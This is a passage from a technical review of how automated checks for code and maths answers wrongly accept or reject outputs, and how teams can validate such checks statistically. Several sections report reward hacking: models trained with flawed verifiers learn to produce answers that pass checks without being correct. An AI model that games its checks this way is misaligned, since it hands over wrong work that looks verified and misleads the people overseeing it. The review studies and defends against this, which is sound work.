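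Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports this account. They had the verifier accept wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range. For most ranges, the models didn't learn to produce answers of the right length reliably, the false acceptance rate stayed below 30%, and the only effect on training was to slow it. *Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, likewise concludes that the harm depends more on whether a model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the error occurs at first.

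But how much the models learned may also explain the difference. Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model improved from about 21% to 86% with a correct verifier, while Zhang's models gained about 2 points. Training that barely changes a model gives it little chance to learn bad habits. With stronger optimisation, models can learn to pass a test without doing the task, so Zhang's result may not hold for longer or more effective training.

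### When the check rejects correct answers

Rule-based matching of mathematical answers mostly errs by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined three widely used checkers that compare a model's final answer with a stored one. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged only 86%, because the rules failed to match equivalent answers written differently, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Recall was lower for stronger models, which solved more of the problems with complicated answers.

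They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with one of these checkers, with and without a small language model that re-examined the answers the rules had rejected. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the rules alone and to 57.3 with the small model added. In general science, where the checker's recall was only 47%, the difference between the two setups was 3.6 points.

However, the second check can also accept wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small verifier that classified a fixed set of answers more accurately. During training, the model learned to produce answers that this verifier wrongly accepted, and the best average score was only 55.6.

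In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by another rule-based checker were correct. This is a share of rejected answers, so it doesn't mean that recall was 61.5%. Early in training, the checker found no correct attempt for about half of the problems, while language models that reviewed the same answers found none for 35%. So for about 15% of problems, the model being trained had written a correct answer but received no learning signal.

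Using a small model to correct wrong rejections raised the average score from 51.82 to 54.46 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.17 to 59.97 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from answers that are hard to check. They also chose training questions on which the rules made mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set. The other three benchmarks used the same rule-based checker for scoring, which may have hidden some improvement.

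In more recent figures, the rejection rate varies widely with settings. *Checking the Checkers* cites a 2026 audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers equivalent to the stored ones. Egashira and colleagues describe recurring rejections as a delay, because a model can learn to avoid the rejected format. But in the table above, when the verifier required a formatting mark, OLMo was still 8.9 points behind after 500 steps.

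A model can't adapt if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a task. A test that requires an unstated function name could do this, as could the CodeContests suites that reject nearly every correct program. The model would learn almost nothing from those tasks, even if it solved them.

For code, wrong acceptances may still be the more harmful error. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with random errors and Youden's index at 0.3, the model in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. With correct tests, it scored 20.8.

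### What small models and short runs leave undecided

Zhang's study covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short Python functions. The 800-step runs used the same 250 training tasks, so they don't show whether wrong rewards would spread on longer or more varied tasks. A larger model might already avoid many of these bugs, or it might find patterns in the tests' gaps that a smaller one misses. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only with errors they had planted in an arithmetic verifier.

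Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and the models rarely exceed 32B parameters. The paper's search, through September 2026, found audits of the tests used for coding agents but no experiments that trained agents on such tests. Repeating Zhang's comparison on whole repositories with a larger model would show whether natural gaps in tests remain mostly a measurement problem when training improves the model substantially.

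## How to validate a set of checks before relying on it

Published error rates don't transfer reliably from one system to another. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that its tests accept 93% of correct human submissions. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same project's tests accepted only 74% of correct human submissions to 7,538 problems, and that the CodeContests tests accepted 54%. A team can get a first estimate of its own system's error rates from a few hundred labels.

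### Define "correct" before looking at outputs

"Correct" can mean that a program passes a hidden test suite, that it does what the task description asks, or that a maintainer would merge it. METR's reviewers rejected many patches that passed such tests, so a check can look good or bad depending on which definition the labellers use. The definition should also cover recurring doubtful cases, such as how slow a program may be and whether it must handle inputs that the task rules out. Settling these in advance limits the criteria drift described earlier.

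Some task descriptions can be read in two ways. Labellers should be able to mark these cases "unclear", because forcing a verdict adds noise that later looks like an error in the check. They also shouldn't see whether the check accepted the output, since that could influence their verdict.

### Draw outputs from the system as it will run

The sample should use the same generator, prompt, output limit and clean-up step as the finished system, and the same kind of task, because a change in any of these can change which errors reach the check.

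For each output, the system should save the stop reason, the verdict of every check, and whether that check had the data it needed. It should run the later checks even when an earlier one has rejected the output, because without their verdicts nobody can work out afterwards what each check contributes.

### Label both accepted and rejected outputs

Suppose a set of checks accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 400. A team labels a random sample of 300 accepted outputs and finds 270 correct. It also labels a random sample of 100 rejected outputs and finds 10 correct.

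| | Outputs | Labelled | Correct among labelled | Estimated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 300 | 270 (90%) | 540 |
| Rejected | 400 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | | 580 |

Precision is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 86 to 93%. Estimated recall is 93% (540 of 580 correct outputs), and the estimated false acceptance rate is 14% (60 of 420 wrong outputs).

Recall is the less certain figure because it depends on only ten correct programs found among the rejected ones. The 95% interval for the share of rejected outputs that are correct is about 5.5% to 17.4%, or 22 to 70 of the 400, so recall could be from about 88% to 96%. If recall matters most, further labels should go to rejected outputs.

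A common mistake is to calculate recall directly from the labelled outputs, which gives 270 out of 280, or 96%. Each accepted output that was labelled represents two outputs, while each rejected one represents four, so the direct calculation gives too little weight to the correct programs that the checks rejected.

Labelling only accepted outputs would give the same precision but would not measure recall. Recall could be anywhere from 57%, if all 400 rejected outputs were correct, to 100%, if none were.

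Checks may accept wrong outputs even when a labelled sample of accepted outputs contains none. If all 300 labelled accepted outputs had been correct, up to about 1% of all accepted outputs could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. For a sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels, so showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 labelled outputs with no errors.

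These intervals also assume that the outputs are independent. Outputs for the same task are not, because a gap in the task's tests can let the same mistake through every time. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between outputs for the same task. If the 300 labels covered ten outputs from each of 30 tasks and ρ were 0.5, they would count as about 55 independent labels, and the interval for precision would widen to about 79 to 95%.

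The simplest remedy is to label one output per task. If a team needs several outputs per task, it can resample whole tasks with replacement, recalculate precision for each resample, and use the spread of the results as the confidence interval.

### Correct for mistakes in the labels

Labels from people, tests or a language model contain errors, and a standard formula can remove their average effect. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs in a group, and p the share that the labeller marks correct. Let a be the share of correct outputs that the labeller marks correct, and b the share of wrong outputs that the labeller marks correct. Then

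p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. The formula fails when a equals b, because the labels then carry no information.

Suppose the labeller in the example mislabels 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong outputs, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. After adjusting for these errors, 94.4% of accepted outputs and 5.6% of rejected outputs are correct. Precision rises from 90% to 94% and recall from 93% to 96%. The labelling errors had nearly doubled the apparent number of correct programs among the rejected ones.

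Someone has to estimate a and b by checking the labeller against more careful verdicts. The correction removes a bias, but the uncertainty in a and b widens the interval for precision. If an expert checks the labeller on 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the interval becomes roughly 89 to 100%.

The labeller's error rates must also hold in the group being corrected. Wrong programs that pass a set of checks are probably harder to recognise than those that fail. If the labeller marked 40% of the wrong programs in the accepted group as correct, the corrected precision would be 91% instead of 94%. The expert should therefore check separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs.

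Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested the formula in simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Their simulated judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each run had 1,000 judged answers and 200 answers with true labels. For most values of the true accuracy, the interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

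They also worked out when a team should skip the cheap labeller and use all its expert labels directly. If cheap labels are unlimited and the labeller is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, the cheap labels never help when that accuracy is below about 85%. At 90% accuracy, they help only if the true share of correct outputs is between about 17 and 83%, so they wouldn't help with a set of checks whose precision is 90%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven language-model judges that Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to help.

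*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing one labeller's error rates for several models. An error in a or b shifts the result in proportion to 1/(a − b), so if a − b is 0.3, an error of one point can shift the result by up to three. If one model's mistakes are harder for the labeller to spot, applying the same correction to every model can bias the comparison between them.

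*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rates of several verifiers without labels, using how often their verdicts agree. The basic method assumes that more than half of the verifiers do better than chance and that, among outputs with the same true label, any three verifiers make errors independently. Language-model verifiers often violate the second assumption, so *FUSE* adjusts their thresholds to reduce the dependence. Parsing and test checks overlap too much for this method, so it is safer to validate them with labeled outputs.

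### Label disputed outputs more often

When a team compares an old set of checks with a new one, labels are more useful for outputs that get different verdicts from the two sets, because outputs that get the same verdict can't show which set is better. *HARDTESTGEN* therefore sampled half of the cases where the verdicts differed and only 5% of the others.

Suppose a new set of checks agrees with an older set on 900 of 1,000 outputs and disagrees on 100. Sampling 5% of the agreements and half of the disagreements requires 45 + 50 = 95 labels. If both sets are wrong on 3 of the 45 sampled agreements, those represent 60 errors, because each label represents 20 outputs. If the new set is wrong on 25 of the 50 sampled disagreements, those represent 50 errors, because each label represents 2 outputs. The new set's estimated error rate is then 110 in 1,000, or 11%. Without this weighting, the estimate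 would be 28 in 95, or 29%.

The same method works with any grouping that separates easy cases from doubtful ones. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor grouping makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, because people still provide the labels. In *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016), grouping reduced the labels needed for a given precision by up to 60% in some cases. But each label in a thinly sampled group has a large weight. In the example, one more error among the 45 shared verdicts would add two points to the error rate.

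### Try to break the checks

A random sample shows how often a set of checks fails, but it may contain few examples of any one weakness. Planting small bugs in a correct program finds weaknesses faster. Here is a correct function body for the largest-sum task from the section on AutoPyVerifier:

```python
best = current = nums[0]
for x in nums[1:]:
    current = max(x, current + x)
    best = max(best, current)
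return best
```

The table shows the results of three checks on this program and four variants. The name check searches the program's text for `def maxSubArray(`, and each of the other two runs the program on one list.

| Variant | Name check | [1, -2, 3] | [-3, -1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Correct, but the name is assigned after the definition | rejects | accepts | accepts |
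| Wrong: the last line is missing | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Wrong: `best` starts at 0 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Wrong: the loop runs over `nums` instead of `nums[1:]` | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The last variant counts the first number twice. It still gives the right answers for both lists, but it returns 10 for [5]. A planted bug that passes everything reveals a missing test, in this case one that uses a list with one positive number. The second row shows why the collection also needs correct programs in unusual styles. Without them, a rule that rejects everything unfamiliar would appear to work very well.

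*AutoCode* uses planted bugs to choose a judging program for interactive contest problems, in which the solution and the judging program exchange messages. A language model writes three candidate judging programs. It also makes small changes to a correct solution, such as replacing `<` with `≤`, shifting an index by one or breaking a tie the wrong way. The system gives priority to candidates that accept the original solution, then picks the one that rejects the most altered versions. It uses 10 legal inputs and 30 that break a rule only slightly to choose a separate program that screens out illegal inputs.

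Planted errors can also reveal mistakes that experts miss. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected formal specifications for 1,006 programming problems, and experts reviewed each one for completeness. The researchers then turned 85% of the specifications' output conditions into runnable programs and tested them on wrong outputs, many from altered solutions. This exposed 60 incomplete specifications. For example, one specification accepted the answer [-9, -8] for a problem that asks for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent.

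A generator's own mistakes may differ greatly from planted bugs, so the share of planted bugs that a set of checks catches doesn't establish its false acceptance rate. Some alterations also leave a program correct, so Xie and colleagues kept only the model-written variants that passed some of the valid tests but not all.

Removing one check at a time shows what each contributes. With the saved verdicts, this requires labels only for the outputs that the check alone rejected. In the worked example, suppose a rule against hesitant comments was the only check that rejected 30 of the outputs, and 12 of those are correct. Without the rule, the set would accept 630 outputs, of which 552 are correct. Precision would fall from 90 to 88%, and recall would rise from 93 to 95%. A team might well drop the rule if it ranks the accepted programs afterwards, but might keep it if it ships them directly.

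A check can be useful even if removing it has little effect. *AutoCode* combines three kinds of test input and accepts 1.3% of the wrong model-written programs for 720 recent contest problems. This rises to 1.7% without the small exhaustive inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs, and 1.4% without the inputs that slow programs down. The three kinds probably catch many of the same programs, and removing two at once would show how much they overlap.

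Each set of checks also needs a comparison with trivial rules. In the worked example, accepting everything gives 58% precision and 100% recall, so the checks add 32 points of precision and lose 7 points of recall. Rejecting everything can also score respectably under some measures, as the AutoPyVerifier results showed. The sample tests alone are a harder baseline to beat, and if they do as well as the full set, the other rules only add code to maintain.

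Finally, the team should count how often a check passed by default, such as when a task had no sample tests. Suppose this happened for 200 of the 600 accepted outputs. Precision might be 97% for the 400 tested outputs and 76% for the other 200, which gives the same 90% overall. If half of the accepted outputs came from tasks without tests, overall precision would fall to about 87% with the same checks.

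### Confirm the result on new tasks

Adjusting a set of checks on labelled outputs inflates its score on those outputs. Suppose that 1,700 rules, about as many as AutoPyVerifier's search could compare, accept or reject each of 60 outputs independently at random, with an even chance of being right each time. The best rule would typically get about 43 right, or 72%, by chance alone. Chance would add less to the best score if the sets of checks were related.

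The remedy is to set some tasks aside before the first adjustment and score the final set of checks on them once. The split has to be by task, because if outputs for one task appear in both groups, a rule that matches that task's particular wrong answer will seem to work on new data.

The team has to repeat the measurement whenever the generator, prompt or output limit changes. Between measurements, the team can watch the acceptance rate, which takes no extra work. If it drops from 60% to 50%, something has changed, though the team can't tell what from the rate alone.

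If only the difficulty of the tasks has changed, the label correction can also be applied to the checks. With the measured recall of 93% and false acceptance rate of 14%, an acceptance rate of 50% implies that about 45% of outputs are correct, down from 58%. Precision is then about 84%. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, provided the error rates stay the same.

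### Choosing the acceptance rule from a pilot

A team can also use labelled data to choose how strict the checks should be. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a pilot of typically 8 to 64 outputs per task, with labels and the verifier's verdicts, to estimate how task difficulty and the verifier's errors vary. It then applies the success formula from the section on theory to predict the result of every available plan, such as "draw four candidates and accept scores above 0.5", and picks the best one within the budget.

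Iyengar fitted the method on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half by *regret*, which is how far the chosen plan falls short of the plan that turns out best. When SPLIT chose thresholds for the model-based verifier on SWE-Bench Verified, average regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for no verifier. A version of SPLIT that assumed the same error rates for every task did little better than the fixed threshold, at 2.36 points.

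With sample tests on CodeContests, regret was 0.62 points, compared with 0.94 for always using the strongest model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tests rarely accepted wrong programs there, so a careful plan had little to improve.

Regret can be small even when the predictions are poor, because an error shared by all plans doesn't change their ranking. On CodeContests, the largest error among the 13 predictions averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, while regret averaged 0.2 to 1.2 points.

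The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 95% probability, regret is at most the spread of the model's errors on the pilot tasks plus

2 · √(½ · (1/C + 1/E) · ln(2K / 0.05))

where C and E are the numbers of pilot and evaluation tasks and K is the number of plans. With 70 tasks in each half and 13 plans, this term alone is 60 points, so the guarantee says nothing useful. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 10,000 tasks in each half. The guarantee also assumes that both halves come from the same population, and near-duplicate candidates violate the success formula's independence assumption.

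SPLIT counts a wrong submission and no submission as equally bad. That suits a contest that doesn't penalize wrong submissions, but a team that ships code may prefer no answer to a wrong one.

### Declining to answer

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, set a limit on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The generator writes one program per task. The program's score is, by default, the average log-probability that the generator gave to its tokens. The system submits the program if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise answers "I don't know".

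To set the threshold, the method takes tasks with a known correct solution and runs that solution on automatically generated inputs to get the expected outputs. It uses these tests to label the generator's programs as correct or wrong. For each of a series of thresholds, it then calculates an upper confidence limit on the share of wrong programs and adds an allowance for labelling errors, 5 points by default. It looks for the most lenient threshold at which the total stays within the target.

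The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability under the default settings, that the true wrong share is no higher than the calculated limit. This guarantee requires many labels. If a threshold accepts 300 labelled programs, 30 of them wrong, and the search tries ten thresholds, the confidence limit is about 15%. With the allowance, the limit rises to 20%, twice the observed share of 10%.

On problems from APPS, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong without selection. With a target error rate of 30%, the method reduced this to 22.4% but answered only 33.7% of the tasks. DeepSeek-R1's error rate without selection was 23.4%. A target of 20% reduced it to 13.2% with about half of the tasks answered, and a target of 15% reduced it to 4.3% with 7.6% answered. On MBPP, the target was 40%, but only 29.4% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong without selection, so the method accepted almost all of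 them. For CodeLlama 13B, the method found no threshold that met the target because the model's probabilities predicted correctness poorly.

In most of these results, a program counts as correct if it would pass at least 65% of the generated tests. During calibration, seven passes in a row are enough to conclude this under the usual binomial bound. In a separate test of GPT-4o, 48.3% of programs were correct under the strict definition and 57.7% were correct when they could fail up to 30% of the tests. A team that needs fully correct code would have to set the allowed failure rate close to zero and run many more tests.

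The guarantee also assumes that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge. It covers the average over all accepted programs, so the share of wrong programs can be much higher than the target for one type of task.

An accept-or-reject check has no threshold to adjust, but the same kind of limit applies. In the worked example, with 30 wrong programs among 300 and no search over thresholds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the wrong share is about 13%. A team that wants a threshold could score programs by the number of tests they pass. Jeong and colleagues tried a score based half on log-probability and half on the pass rate on extra tests. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MBPP, selecting by this score lowered the wrong share from 49.1% to 14.5%, with 57.6% of the tasks still answered.

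### How much validation a use needs

A filter that only discards obvious failures before ranking needs the least validation. Its main risk is discarding the only correct candidate, so most of the outputs a team labels should be ones the filter rejected. If a random sample of 100 rejected outputs contains no correct program, then at most about 3% of all rejected outputs are correct, at 95% confidence. A team can do this for a parsing check in an afternoon.

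To validate a stopping rule, the team needs to label accepted outputs, including those accepted after many attempts, which are wrong more often. For a check that provides training rewards, the team needs to label outputs task by task, because one such audit predicted where wrong programs would later earn reward. The team should also draw new samples during training, because the model may learn new ways to pass the check.

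Releasing code without review requires the most evidence. The team must first decide what share of wrong programs it can tolerate. To show that the share is below 1%, it needs about 300 labelled programs with none wrong, or about 470 with one wrong. The set in the worked example, with one wrong program in ten, falls far short of that. If a single error could delete customer data, the team needs not only an average over ordinary tasks but also tests aimed at that failure and limits on what the code can do when it runs.

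### When a full test suite is cheaper

For a small system with a good test suite, running the full suite makes more sense than validating a weaker substitute. At Orlanski and colleagues' prices, replacing the full suite with ten tests and a vote saves about $27 per 100,000 contest programs. Labelling 400 outputs for validation would cost about $1,700, assuming five minutes each at $50 an hour. The savings would cover that only after about six million programs.

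But a team with a trusted suite doesn't need to buy those labels, because running the suite produces them for a few cents. The team can then use the cheap checks to discard programs and run the full suite on the rest. Every accepted program must still pass the suite, so the cheap checks can't let additional wrong programs through, and the team only needs to verify that they reject few correct ones.

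The objection is weaker when no suite exists. Generating tests with GPT-4o for *HARDTESTGEN* cost an average of $0.23 per problem, which is cheap for a fixed collection of tasks. However, computing the expected outputs required a correct human solution, and only 68% of the collected problems had one. A system that writes new programs on request usually has no such solution. In a large repository, a full suite may also take too long to run. The suite can also be wrong (some CodeContests tests reject nearly every correct program), so a team should label at least a small sample of the suite's verdicts too.
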